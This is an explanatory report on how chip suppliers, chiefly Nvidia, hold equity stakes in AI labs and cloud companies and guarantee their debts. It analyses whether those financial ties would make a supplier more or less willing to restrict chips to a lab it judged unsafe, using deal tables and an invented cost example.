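# Chipmakers' equity stakes in AI labs and vendor financing: conflict of interest or leverage over safety?

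## What it means for a chip supplier to own or finance its customers

Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, holds more than half of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI data centres, according to Reuters reporter Godoy. It also owns shares in many of the companies that use its chips, and has promised to cover part of the rent for some of them if they fail to pay. Other suppliers have made similar deals. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have invested billions in Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and uses both companies' cloud services.

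Public debate about these arrangements is mostly about whether they inflate Nvidia's sales and who loses if the AI boom ends, but they also bear on safety. Training a leading AI model takes a very large number of chips, so a supplier that judged a customer reckless could slow it down by selling it fewer. Owning part of that customer might make the supplier less willing to do so, but the customer might also listen to a part-owner's concerns when it would ignore an ordinary seller's.

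### Who makes, buys and rents the chips

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design AI chips for general sale, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. These companies mostly outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps in the chip supply chain, including design and production, and only tens of organisations developing frontier AI.

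The companies that train leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are known as AI labs. Many of them rent much of their computing from cloud providers, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. These AI cloud companies, which the financial press often calls "neoclouds", buy AI chips and rent out their use. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) estimated that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. A lab can therefore depend heavily on Nvidia's chips without buying any directly from Nvidia, and a chipmaker that wanted to limit such a lab would have to work through the cloud provider.

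A supplier could influence a lab partly because chips are physical goods. Unlike a training method, which spreads once published, a chip sits in one building, and whoever controls that building controls its use. Supply is also short. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the same quarter, and a seller with more orders than chips has to decide which customers wait.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power could play a key part in regulating AI companies, much as banks do in finance when they check who their customers are. It notes that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank. The argument rests on the providers' place in the supply chain, so it would hold even for a provider that owned no shares in its customers.

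In October 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he would stop supplying chips to a customer developing unsafe AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He added that he would talk to the company first and that he thought current fears were overblown. Huang resigned the following month and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, so it is unclear whether his statement still binds anyone.

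### Sales, shares and credit support

A supplier can have money riding on a customer through sales, through shares or through credit support.

A supplier that only sells chips to a customer earns its margin on each order. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct cost of the goods, was 75% in the quarter to July 2026. If the customer later fails, the supplier keeps the payments it has already received but loses future orders.

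A chipmaker with an equity stake in a customer owns shares, or rights to shares, in that company. The stake rises in value with the customer, so the chipmaker gains from anything that makes the customer more valuable, including things unrelated to chips. Shares can also carry votes or a board seat, though many do not.

Credit support means lending the customer money or letting it rely on the supplier's credit standing. The most important form here is the guarantee, a promise to pay some of the customer's obligations, such as rent, if the customer defaults. Nvidia says guarantees are needed because labs and AI cloud companies have plenty of demand for computing but cannot yet get long leases and cheap borrowing on their own credit. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026), published while Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for OpenAI, said that a guarantee lowers the customer's borrowing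 costs and exposes Nvidia if the debt goes unpaid. The supplier does not necessarily spend any cash at the outset. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the US Federal Reserve's observation that such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects without an immediate, direct effect on their own balance sheets.

Vendor financing is any money or credit support from a seller that helps a buyer pay for the seller's goods. The practice is old. A 2026 Financial Times column, *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't*, compared Nvidia with the telecoms equipment makers, planemakers and department stores that financed their own customers. Only some equity purchases count as vendor financing. When a supplier buys new shares from a lab, the lab gets cash that it can spend on chips, so the purchase is both an investment and vendor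 financing. If the supplier instead buys existing shares from another investor, it gains a stake without financing the lab, because the lab receives none of the money.

Circular financing means that a supplier's money or credit goes to a customer and returns as sales. For example, a supplier might pay $10 billion for new shares in a lab, which then spends $8 billion of that on the supplier's chips and $2 billion on salaries and electricity. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost the supplier $2 billion to produce, so it has paid out $12 billion and taken in $8 billion. The supplier ends up with $4 billion less cash, $8 billion of reported revenue, and shares that cost $10 billion.

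Whether that was a bargain depends on who else wanted the chips. If nobody did, the supplier in effect bought a $10 billion stake for $4 billion. If other buyers wanted them, it could have sold them the same chips without investing anything, so the stake cost it the full $10 billion.

A guarantee makes the loop harder to see, because the supplier may never have to pay anything. The supplier promises to cover the lab's rent if the lab defaults, so a landlord who would otherwise have refused the lab leases it a data centre. The lab then buys the supplier's chips to fill the building.

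A Financial Times columnist objects to the word "circular" and considers "back to back" a fairer description. The columnist argues that customers do not necessarily spend the investment on chips, and that when they do, Nvidia gives nothing away, because it books the sale and still owns the shares. However, The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) cites OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the money OpenAI raises goes primarily on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia supplied only $30 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, though, and no one can tell which investor's money paid for the chips.

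For safety, the supplier's exposure matters more than tracing the money. If the lab in the invented example collapses a year later, the supplier loses both its shares and next year's $8 billion order. Equity analyst James Kisner called Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kisner had a general slump in AI spending in mind, but a supplier faces the same two losses when a single customer gets into trouble, even if the supplier caused the trouble by withholding chips.

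### What restricting a customer could look like

Here, a supplier restricts a customer when it refuses, delays or reduces sales, or attaches conditions to them, because of how the buyer behaves. Cutting an order because the buyer has not paid or the factory is behind does not count.

The bluntest response for a supplier worried about a lab's conduct is to refuse to sell to it. The supplier could also delay the lab's order by, say, two quarters, which would hurt the lab because its rivals would be installing the next generation of chips in the meantime. It could fill only 60% of the order. Or it could sell the whole amount on a safety condition, a contract term that makes chips or money depend on the buyer's safety practice. The buyer might have to pass an outside audit before the next shipment, or report serious incidents to the supplier within a few days. Suppliers already attach commercial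 conditions to their deals, and a safety condition would use the same legal tools for a different purpose. In return for guaranteeing OpenAI's leases at a site in Ohio, for example, Nvidia obtained a promise that the site would host Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

All these measures mainly affect a lab's future access to chips. Chips already owned by the lab, or by the company it rents computing from, keep working. Nvidia has opposed proposals for built-in mechanisms that could disable them, arguing that these would create vulnerabilities and legal risk. A cloud company has more immediate control because it runs the machines and could stop a customer's work the same day, if the contract allows. A restricted lab can also look for chips or rented computing elsewhere, so one supplier acting alone may only send the order to a competitor.

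Chip suppliers ordinarily do none of this and sell to anyone who can pay and may lawfully buy. Nvidia promotes its reach, describing its platform in its results for the quarter to April 2026 as the only one that runs in every cloud and powers every frontier model. US export rules require licences for many sales of advanced chips abroad, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued interim rules against "foreign actors" using advanced computing built on American technology. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. But these rules depend largely on who the user is and where it is based. An American lab with poor safety practices remains a lawful buyer, and any restriction on it would have to be the supplier's choice.

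### Would a part-owner be softer or stricter?

One answer is that a supplier will not restrict chips to a lab it partly owns. A supplier with no financial ties to the lab would lose only the order. A part-owner would also bear some of the lab's loss in value, because a lab that gets fewer chips trains its next model later and loses ground to rivals. If the supplier has also guaranteed the lab's rent, a restriction that weakens the lab makes it more likely that the landlord will call on the guarantee.

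Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt Law School, told Godoy that the investment in OpenAI gives Nvidia an incentive to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors, or to sell to them on worse terms. The similar worry for safety is that a supplier would be strict with labs it has no stake in and lenient with the one it partly owns. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that every customer would remain a top priority "with or without any equity stake". Keeping to that would answer the charge of favouritism, but it would not help much with safety, since a supplier could treat all its customers equally by restricting none of them.

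The rival answer starts from the same exposure and draws the opposite lesson. A seller that has already banked its payment has little reason to care what the buyer does next. An owner does have a reason, because a disaster at the lab could bring lawsuits, a forced shutdown or a flight of customers, and any of these would sink the shares. An owner may also have votes with which to object. A financier gets to ask questions before it commits: Kress told analysts in November 2026 that Nvidia looks "very deeply" at a company and its plans before it helps to finance a data centre. (She was describing a check on the business, and did not mention safety.)

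A financial tie can encourage restraint, at least in commercial matters. Nvidia has agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent to others. Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar reason that this discourages Nvidia from selling CoreWeave more chips than it can use, since Nvidia would have to pay for the surplus capacity.

How far that reasoning applies to safety depends on whether the lab has to pay for the harm its systems cause. If courts or regulators make it pay, its owners lose money. If the harm falls on outsiders and the lab pays nothing, the value of its shares may hardly change, and the supplier has no more reason to prevent the harm than any other decent company. It also depends on how likely the supplier's managers think a disaster is. Restricting a lab brings them a certain and immediate loss, while a disaster is only possible, so they will see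 interference as a threat to their stake unless they think a disaster is likely enough that interfering would protect it.

The stake may also matter little compared with the sales. Huang's public statements in autumn 2026 fit this reading fairly well. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that he said labs with unsafe experiments would have to shut, and cited civil and criminal liability over rogue AI agents, but called the labs' own fears a "distraction". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026) reports that his remedy was to accelerate. The labs, meanwhile, were asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, and *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Huang as suggesting that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk was also a sales pitch. Nvidia was therefore resisting a restraint that labs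 it partly owned wanted. A wish to sell chips, or a sincere belief that the danger is small, explains this more easily than concern for the value of its stakes in them.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that its sales matter more to it than its shareholdings, though less firmly than one might expect. In the quarter to October 2026 it took in $115.8 billion of revenue and made net gains of $1.8 billion on shares. But in the previous six months those gains were $23.7 billion, about a fifth as much as its operating income, and most were paper profits that a fall in the labs' value could wipe out. Company-wide totals are also the wrong measure for a decision about a single lab. A supplier deciding whether to restrict a lab has to compare its sales to that lab, minus what it could sell to others instead, with its stake in the lab and the commitments it has made on the lab's behalf.

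## What Nvidia and other chip suppliers hold in AI labs and cloud companies

Comparing a supplier's sales to a lab with its stake in that lab requires knowing the size of the stake, and headlines are a poor guide to it. Nvidia said in 2025 that it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and the following year it agreed to buy $30 billion of shares. The first figure is an announced sum, which is only an intention. A committed sum is one that a signed contract obliges the supplier to pay, sometimes only if certain conditions are met first. A paid sum is money the supplier has already transferred.

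The table lists Nvidia's main arrangements with individual labs and AI cloud companies. It leaves out many smaller holdings whose size Nvidia has not announced.

| Customer | Date | Form | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Letter of intent to buy shares | Up to $100 billion | Announced; a smaller purchase took its place |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | New shares | $30 billion | Committed; probably paid in instalments |
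| OpenAI | July 2026 | Guarantee under discussion | $250 billion | Press reports only |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Guarantee of leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed; not yet in force |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | New shares | Up to $10 billion | Announced; at least partly paid |
| xAI | January 2026 | New shares, since exchanged for SpaceX shares | Reportedly up to $2 billion | Bought; exact sum undisclosed |
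| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Promise to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent out | $6.3 billion | Committed until 2032 |
| CoreWeave | January 2026 | New shares | $2 billion | Bought |
| Nebius | March 2026 | Rights to new shares, paid for in advance | $2 billion | Bought |
| IREN | May 2026 | Five-year right to buy shares | Up to $2.1 billion | Nothing due unless Nvidia uses the right |

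### OpenAI

Nvidia's first investment in OpenAI was reportedly about $100 million, in a funding round in October 2024. Under a letter of intent in September 2025, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would invest the money in steps, as each gigawatt came into use. Letters of intent are usually not binding on either company.

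Nvidia and OpenAI did not sign a binding contract for the $100 billion. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed instead to buy $30 billion of shares in a funding round that OpenAI later closed at $122 billion. Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI put its value after the round at $852 billion, and at that price $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company.

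It is less clear how much of the $30 billion Nvidia has paid, because its accounts give only one total for all its private shareholdings, but it had probably not paid in full by 26 April. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia reported net additions to its private shareholdings of $31.0 billion in the first half of its financial year. Only $17.9 billion of that fell in the first three months, to 26 April. If Nvidia had paid OpenAI in full by then, the additions should have been at least $30 billion, unless it was also selling other private shares. It sold only $7.2 billion of shares of all kinds in the whole half-year.

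Nvidia's July figures also indicate that it had probably not yet paid all of the money for OpenAI and Anthropic by late that month. It valued its private holdings at $47.9 billion, including $9.1 billion of accumulated paper gains and a small amount of losses, so the shares had cost it about $39 billion. The $30 billion for OpenAI and the $10 billion announced for Anthropic total $40 billion, even without Nvidia's other private holdings. Nvidia also reported $25 billion of further commitments to buy shares in "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", $18 billion of it due by January 2027. How much of this was for OpenAI is not public.

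The guarantee is larger than the shareholding, and its reported size also changed considerably. In July 2026, the press reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of $250 billion. The one it signed in August is capped at $105 billion and covers leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of computing at a site in Pike County, Ohio, which the developer, SB Energy, is to build in nine phases. Nvidia may also choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. At the same rate of roughly $25 billion a gigawatt, this would bring the total to about $200 billion, closer to the figure in the press reports, though Nvidia has no obligation to go that far.

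Nvidia also does not owe the $105 billion today. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its financial year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Until then, OpenAI has no payments covered by these guarantees on which it could default. Nvidia's current financial tie to OpenAI is therefore mostly its shares and whatever it still has to pay for them. A much larger liability should build up from 2028 if construction goes to plan.

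### Anthropic and xAI

Nvidia and Anthropic announced their partnership on 18 November 2025. Nvidia was to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its new $30 billion funding round included part of the promised investments from Nvidia and Microsoft. The amount Nvidia has paid since then and its percentage stake in Anthropic are not public.

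The deal made Nvidia an investor in Anthropic, which mostly buys from Nvidia indirectly. In its results for the quarter to October 2026, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), Nvidia said it had expanded Anthropic's access to its chips "through cloud providers".

xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, is harder to follow because it no longer exists as a separate company. The press reported in October 2025 that Nvidia would put up to $2 billion into xAI, and in January 2026 xAI named Nvidia as an investor in a $20 billion funding round. A month later SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took xAI over and paid for it in SpaceX shares. Anyone who had owned part of xAI now owned part of SpaceX. Nvidia's xAI stake and the SpaceX shares it received in exchange are the same investment, and counting both would count it twice.

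The takeover also made the value of Nvidia's stake less dependent on the lab. SpaceX reportedly valued itself at $1 trillion in the exchange and xAI at $250 billion, so the AI business made up a fifth of the combined company. On those figures, if the AI business had lost half its value, Nvidia's SpaceX shares would have lost 10%, whereas its original stake in xAI would have lost half. Nvidia still sells to the group, and in the same November results it named SpaceXSI, apparently the group's AI arm, as one of the companies about to run its newest systems.

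One entry in Nvidia's July accounts may relate to SpaceX. Nvidia moved $12.3 billion of holdings out of its private portfolio that quarter, mainly because the companies' shares had begun trading publicly. Nvidia did not name the companies in its note on those holdings. The sum is several times what Nvidia reportedly put into xAI, so either that investment had grown a great deal or other companies were involved.

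### AI cloud companies and smaller labs

Nvidia has several financial ties to CoreWeave, one of its customers. It had owned CoreWeave shares since 2023 and placed an order for $250 million more when the company went public in March 2025. That September, Nvidia agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave could not rent to others, under a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it bought about 23 million more shares at $87.20 each, for a total of $2 billion. CoreWeave issued these shares itself, so the purchase was vendor financing as well as an investment.

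In March 2026 Nvidia invested the same amount, $2 billion, in Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, but used a different instrument, pre-funded warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price, and the holder of a pre-funded warrant has already paid almost all of that price. In economic terms Nvidia owns the shares, although it has not yet received them. IREN, a bitcoin miner that has turned to AI computing, gave Nvidia an ordinary warrant to buy up to 30 million shares at $70 each. If IREN's shares never rise above $70, Nvidia can let the warrant expire and lose nothing.

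Nvidia reported that it had received warrants in listed companies during the quarter to July. Exercising all of them would cost $4.8 billion, but Nvidia valued the warrants themselves at $824 million. Headlines tend to cite the larger figure, but the smaller one is closer to what Nvidia would lose if the companies failed.

Nvidia's promises to pay for unrented capacity extend well beyond CoreWeave. They totaled $36 billion in July and $32 billion on 25 October, according to figures that Kress gave analysts and Osmonbekov reported. Nvidia may end up paying much less, because its obligation shrinks when the cloud companies sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. If demand for computing fell, they would find fewer buyers and Nvidia would have to pay more of the total.

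Nvidia's guarantees have been growing faster. In July it had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of rent for unnamed AI cloud companies. In October its guarantees of all kinds totaled $118 billion, including the $105 billion for Ohio. The remaining $13 billion or so was nearly four times the July figure.

Nvidia provides two further kinds of support that public debate has mostly overlooked. First, it has signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases in its own name, which it expects to transfer to other companies. The leases run for about fifteen years and should begin between early 2027 and early 2029. Nvidia is the tenant until another company takes over a lease, which is a firmer obligation than guaranteeing another tenant's rent. Second, it gives some buyers longer to pay. Most must pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia has allowed customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year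 when they were building large data centres. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January. Much of that increase must reflect higher sales, and Nvidia does not disclose how much comes from the longer payment terms.

Among the smaller labs, Nvidia has invested in France's Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The size of these funding rounds is usually public, but Nvidia's part is not. For instance, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, with Nvidia among several other investors. A report that Nvidia backed a €1.7 billion round therefore gives little indication of how much Nvidia has at stake.

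Nvidia agreed in the quarter to October to buy all of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, according to the results reprinted by TechPowerUp. Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models and is not a lab in the sense used here, but the purchase would make Nvidia the owner of a service on which many labs publish their work.

### The portfolio as a whole

On 26 July 2026, Nvidia held $47.9 billion of non-marketable equity (shares, mostly in private companies, that do not trade on an exchange). It held another $47.7 billion of shares and share rights in listed companies. Together these made up about 30% of its total assets. A further $3.3 billion was in what Nvidia calls infrastructure financiers, companies that fund data centres.

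Most of these holdings are very recent. Nvidia (2026) reported that its revenue grew by 65% in the year to January 2026, to $215.9 billion. Over the same year, its private holdings grew more than sixfold, from $3.4 billion to $22.3 billion. They then nearly doubled in one quarter. Nvidia's balance sheet for 26 April shows $43.4 billion of non-marketable securities, a category that includes its stakes in the infrastructure financiers.

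Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, equal to 57% of its operating cash flow, and borrowed $25 billion in June for general purposes. By 25 October its share purchases for the year had reached $58.1 billion, so it spent about $15.7 billion in the third quarter. Adding the third quarter's purchases and gains to the July holdings gives roughly $115 billion, before subtracting anything Nvidia sold in the meantime. James Kisner, the analyst who called Nvidia "double exposed", expects Kress to continue Huang's investing with slightly more caution.

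Only part of Nvidia's portfolio is invested in its customers. Its publicly traded holdings include Intel, the processor maker, in which Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion at $23.28 a share. That bought about 215 million shares, so each $10 rise in Intel's share price adds more than $2 billion to the value of Nvidia's holdings, regardless of how any AI lab performs. Nvidia has also bought shares in Nokia, which makes telecoms equipment, and Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. Some of the money also goes to Nvidia's suppliers. Kress told analysts in November that suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" to raise production, and called helping them a very good use of Nvidia's money. Customers probably make up a large part of the total, since Nvidia's biggest announced purchases are in OpenAI and Anthropic, but the exact split can't be calculated from the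 published figures.

The two halves of the portfolio also follow different accounting rules. Listed shares have a daily market price, but Nvidia carries most of its private shares at what it paid for them. It changes that figure when it sees evidence of a new price, typically because the issuing company has sold similar shares to someone else, or when it concludes that the shares have lost value. If a lab doubles in value without selling any shares, Nvidia need not change the figure. If the lab then raises money at the higher price, Nvidia may record several quarters' worth of gains at once. The $47.9 billion therefore mixes old and new prices, and could be well below or above what the shares would fetch.

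Nvidia could not easily have sold its stakes before making a decision likely to hurt the companies it had invested in. Private shares have few buyers, and at least $36.9 billion of its listed holdings, more than three quarters, came with temporary restrictions on sale.

These accounting rules explain why the contribution of shareholdings to Nvidia's profit varies so much from quarter to quarter. Net gains on shares were $15.9 billion in the quarter to April, nearly 23% of pre-tax income, and $7.8 billion in the quarter to July, or 11%. Over those two quarters, the first half of the financial year, they made up $23.7 billion of Nvidia's $141.4 billion pre-tax income, or about 17%. In the quarter to October they fell to $1.8 billion, equal to about 2% of operating income of $77.5 billion. According to Osmonbekov, the $1.8 billion net gain included a $1 billion loss on shares that do not trade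 on an exchange.

Of the $23.7 billion for the first half, $12.5 billion came from increases in the value of listed shares that Nvidia still held and $7.5 billion from increases in the value of private ones, leaving about $4 billion for completed sales and everything else. Almost all of the gain on listed shares came in one quarter, and because those shares include Intel, it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from stakes in Nvidia's customers. The 17% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of Nvidia's first-half income that came from such stakes.

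### AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Nvidia's competitors have similar ties to the same labs, and in several cases larger ones. The table lists the main deals up to spring 2026.

| Supplier and lab | Date | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI | October 2025 | Warrant that lets OpenAI buy AMD shares | Up to 160 million shares |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 2023 to 2025 | Notes that convert into shares | $8 billion invested |
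| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2026 | Further investment | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion later |
| Amazon and OpenAI | February 2026 | New shares | $15 billion at first, $35 billion on conditions |
| Google and Anthropic | 2023 to 2025 | Shares and convertible notes | More than $3 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | April 2026 | Further investment | $10 billion at first, up to $30 billion on conditions |
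| Microsoft and OpenAI | October 2025 | Shares, after OpenAI's reorganisation | About 27% of the company |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | November 2025 | New shares | Up to $5 billion |

In AMD's deal, unlike the others, the customer gets shares in the supplier. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and in return AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in batches as it installs the chips, but only if AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the money on chips, so the warrant is in effect a very large discount, given in AMD stock. AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in February 2026.

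The warrant gives OpenAI an owner's interest in AMD, so OpenAI profits when AMD does well, but it gives AMD no stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI's value fell by half, AMD might lose future orders, but it would have no OpenAI shares to write down. Nvidia's deal with OpenAI also involves tens of billions of dollars, but it makes Nvidia's own wealth depend directly on what OpenAI is worth.

Amazon and Google resemble Nvidia more closely, except that they mainly rent out their chips rather than sell them. A lab that trains on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs pays for the chip and the cloud service together. When Amazon increased its investment in April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That is at least three times what Amazon will have invested in Anthropic, even if it pays all the later instalments. However, the $100 billion is revenue,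 and Amazon has to cover its costs from it.

Amazon, like Nvidia and Microsoft, has invested in both of the leading independent labs. It committed $50 billion to OpenAI, the largest contribution to the round that Nvidia joined with $30 billion, although only $15 billion of Amazon's money was due at the start. Google rents computing to OpenAI but did not take part in that round.

Ownership percentages are available for some of these holdings. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings made public in March 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, a stake it valued at around $135 billion. Both labs have since issued many new shares, which dilutes any investor that does not buy its proportional part, so neither percentage can be assumed to hold at the end of 2026. Microsoft's 27% was still several times the share that Nvidia later bought for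 $30 billion.

The effect on profits can also be larger at these companies. Amazon reported $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, equal to about 55% of its $17.4 billion operating income that quarter. Nvidia's gains on its entire portfolio, including Intel, were about 30% of its operating income in their best quarter of 2026.

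## How a shareholding changes the cost of limiting a customer

A supplier that restricts a lab it partly owns loses on both its sales and its shares, and sometimes the shares account for most of the loss. Leaving aside for the moment anything the supplier gains from a safer lab, the cost to it is:

C = m(1 − r)ΔS + sΔV − Σ sⱼΔVⱼ

ΔS is the value of the sales the supplier withholds, and m is its gross margin. The resale share, r, is the fraction of the withheld chips that the supplier can sell to others at the same margin. If it can sell all of them, r is 1 and it loses no profit on sales.

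Here, s is the fraction of the lab that the supplier owns and ΔV is the fall in the lab's value, so sΔV is the supplier's part of that fall. The rest of the formula covers the supplier's shares in competing labs, some of which become more valuable when their rival falls behind. If the supplier owns a fraction sⱼ of a lab that gains ΔVⱼ, its part of the gain is sⱼΔVⱼ, and Σ means that these amounts are added together.

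Economists describe part-owners in much the same way. Hunold and Schlütter (2019), in *Vertical Financial Interest and Corporate Influence*, write the total profit of a supplier with shares in one buyer as its own operating profit plus its percentage of the buyer's. C is the drop in that total when the supplier restricts the buyer, with the lab's value standing in for its profit, because most of what investors pay for in an AI lab is profit they expect later. (A guarantee of the lab's rent would add a further cost.)

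### An invented example

Suppose a supplier with a 75% margin owns 4% of a lab worth $800 billion and delays $5 billion of chips to it. The lab's next model comes out late, and the lab loses 5% of its value, or $40 billion. The supplier loses $1.6 billion on its stake, whether or not it later sells the chips.

The supplier's loss on sales depends on how many of the chips it can sell to other buyers. If nobody else wants them and the lab buys from a competitor in the meantime, the supplier loses 75% of $5 billion, or $3.75 billion. If it sells 90% of them to other buyers, it loses only $375 million.

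| Withheld chips sold to others | Lost profit on sales | Loss on the 4% stake | Total cost | Stake's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.75 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.35 billion | 30% |
| 50% | $1.88 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.48 billion | 46% |
| 57% | $1.61 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.21 billion | 50% |
| 90% | $0.38 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.98 billion | 81% |
| All | Nothing | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | 100% |

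The supplier loses as much on its shares as on sales if it can sell about 57% of the withheld chips to other customers. If it can sell more than that, it loses more on the shares, so a shareholding affects its decision most when chips are sold out.

A shortage is also when a restriction costs least overall. A supplier with no shares in the lab could then restrict it at almost no cost, but with the 4% stake the same decision would cost $1.6 billion or more. In a glut, any supplier would hesitate to turn away a $5 billion order, and the stake only adds to that reluctance.

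The 5% fall in value is the least certain number in the example, and it may be too high for an order of this size. If the lab lost only 1% of its value, the supplier would lose $0.32 billion on its stake, and that would exceed its loss on sales only if the resale share passed 91%. But a lab that loses an order during a shortage will struggle to replace the chips, so scarcity probably increases the fall in value as well as reducing the lost sales.

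The invented stake is close in size to Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, but the invented order is small. Nvidia expects about $40 billion of revenue from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, its newest system, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达CFO：存储采购成本大涨 供应是限制产能主要瓶颈* (2026), a Chinese report on its August earnings call. At a 75% margin, a gigawatt brings in $30 billion of gross profit, as much as Nvidia agreed to pay for its OpenAI stake. If Nvidia withheld a gigawatt that nobody else wanted, it would lose as much as if its OpenAI shares became worthless. If other buyers took 90% of it, Nvidia would lose $3 billion of profit on sales, about what it would lose on its shares if OpenAI's value fell by a tenth.

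The example also leaves out competing labs. If half of the lost $40 billion moved to a rival in which the supplier owned 3%, the supplier would get back $0.6 billion, leaving a net loss on its shares of $1 billion. A supplier that owned the same percentage of every lab would lose nothing on its shares by restricting one of them if the others together gained exactly what that lab lost. Nvidia's stakes in several labs partly offset each other in this way, though outsiders can't tell how much without knowing its percentage of Anthropic.

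### How scarce Nvidia's chips are now

Nvidia is selling everything it can make. In August 2026 it forecast its sales a full year ahead for the first time. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, reported that the forecast reflected the supply Nvidia could secure rather than the demand for its products. Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, estimated that the shortfall could exceed $100 billion and found that resellers of Nvidia's systems were waiting up to a year for some deliveries. The analysts and resellers Martin quoted said the labs' calls for a slowdown that September had not reduced orders.

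The shortage has since eased only a little. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75% in November (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). On 1 December, Kress said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

Nvidia could probably resell nearly all of a $5 billion order like the one in the invented example. Its sales for the first three quarters of its financial year, plus its forecast for the fourth, total about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to $741 billion the following year, and a doubling would raise it to $847 billion. If customers still want what they wanted in August, the difference is a rough estimate of unmet demand, about $106 billion, or roughly twenty times the order.

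The true gap is likely to be smaller than $106 billion, since buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need to get a bigger allocation. Finding a new buyer also takes time if the buyer has no building with enough power ready for the machines. Some resales would defeat the purpose of withholding the chips, because a cloud company could buy them and rent them to the same lab. The supplier would then lose nothing on its sales or its shares, since the lab would still have the computing it wanted.

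Even so, the shortage means that keeping Huang's October promise to cut off unsafe customers would cost Nvidia less than it sounds. Huang is again in a position to keep it, because Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on 22 November, ten days after he resigned. If the customer were OpenAI, Nvidia would mostly lose value in its OpenAI shares.

The chip shortage will not last forever. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the financial year ending in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chips sit, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level, with the increase due in the third quarter of 2028. Substrates are only one component, and memory chips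 are the tighter constraint, but suppliers are clearly preparing for higher chip production.

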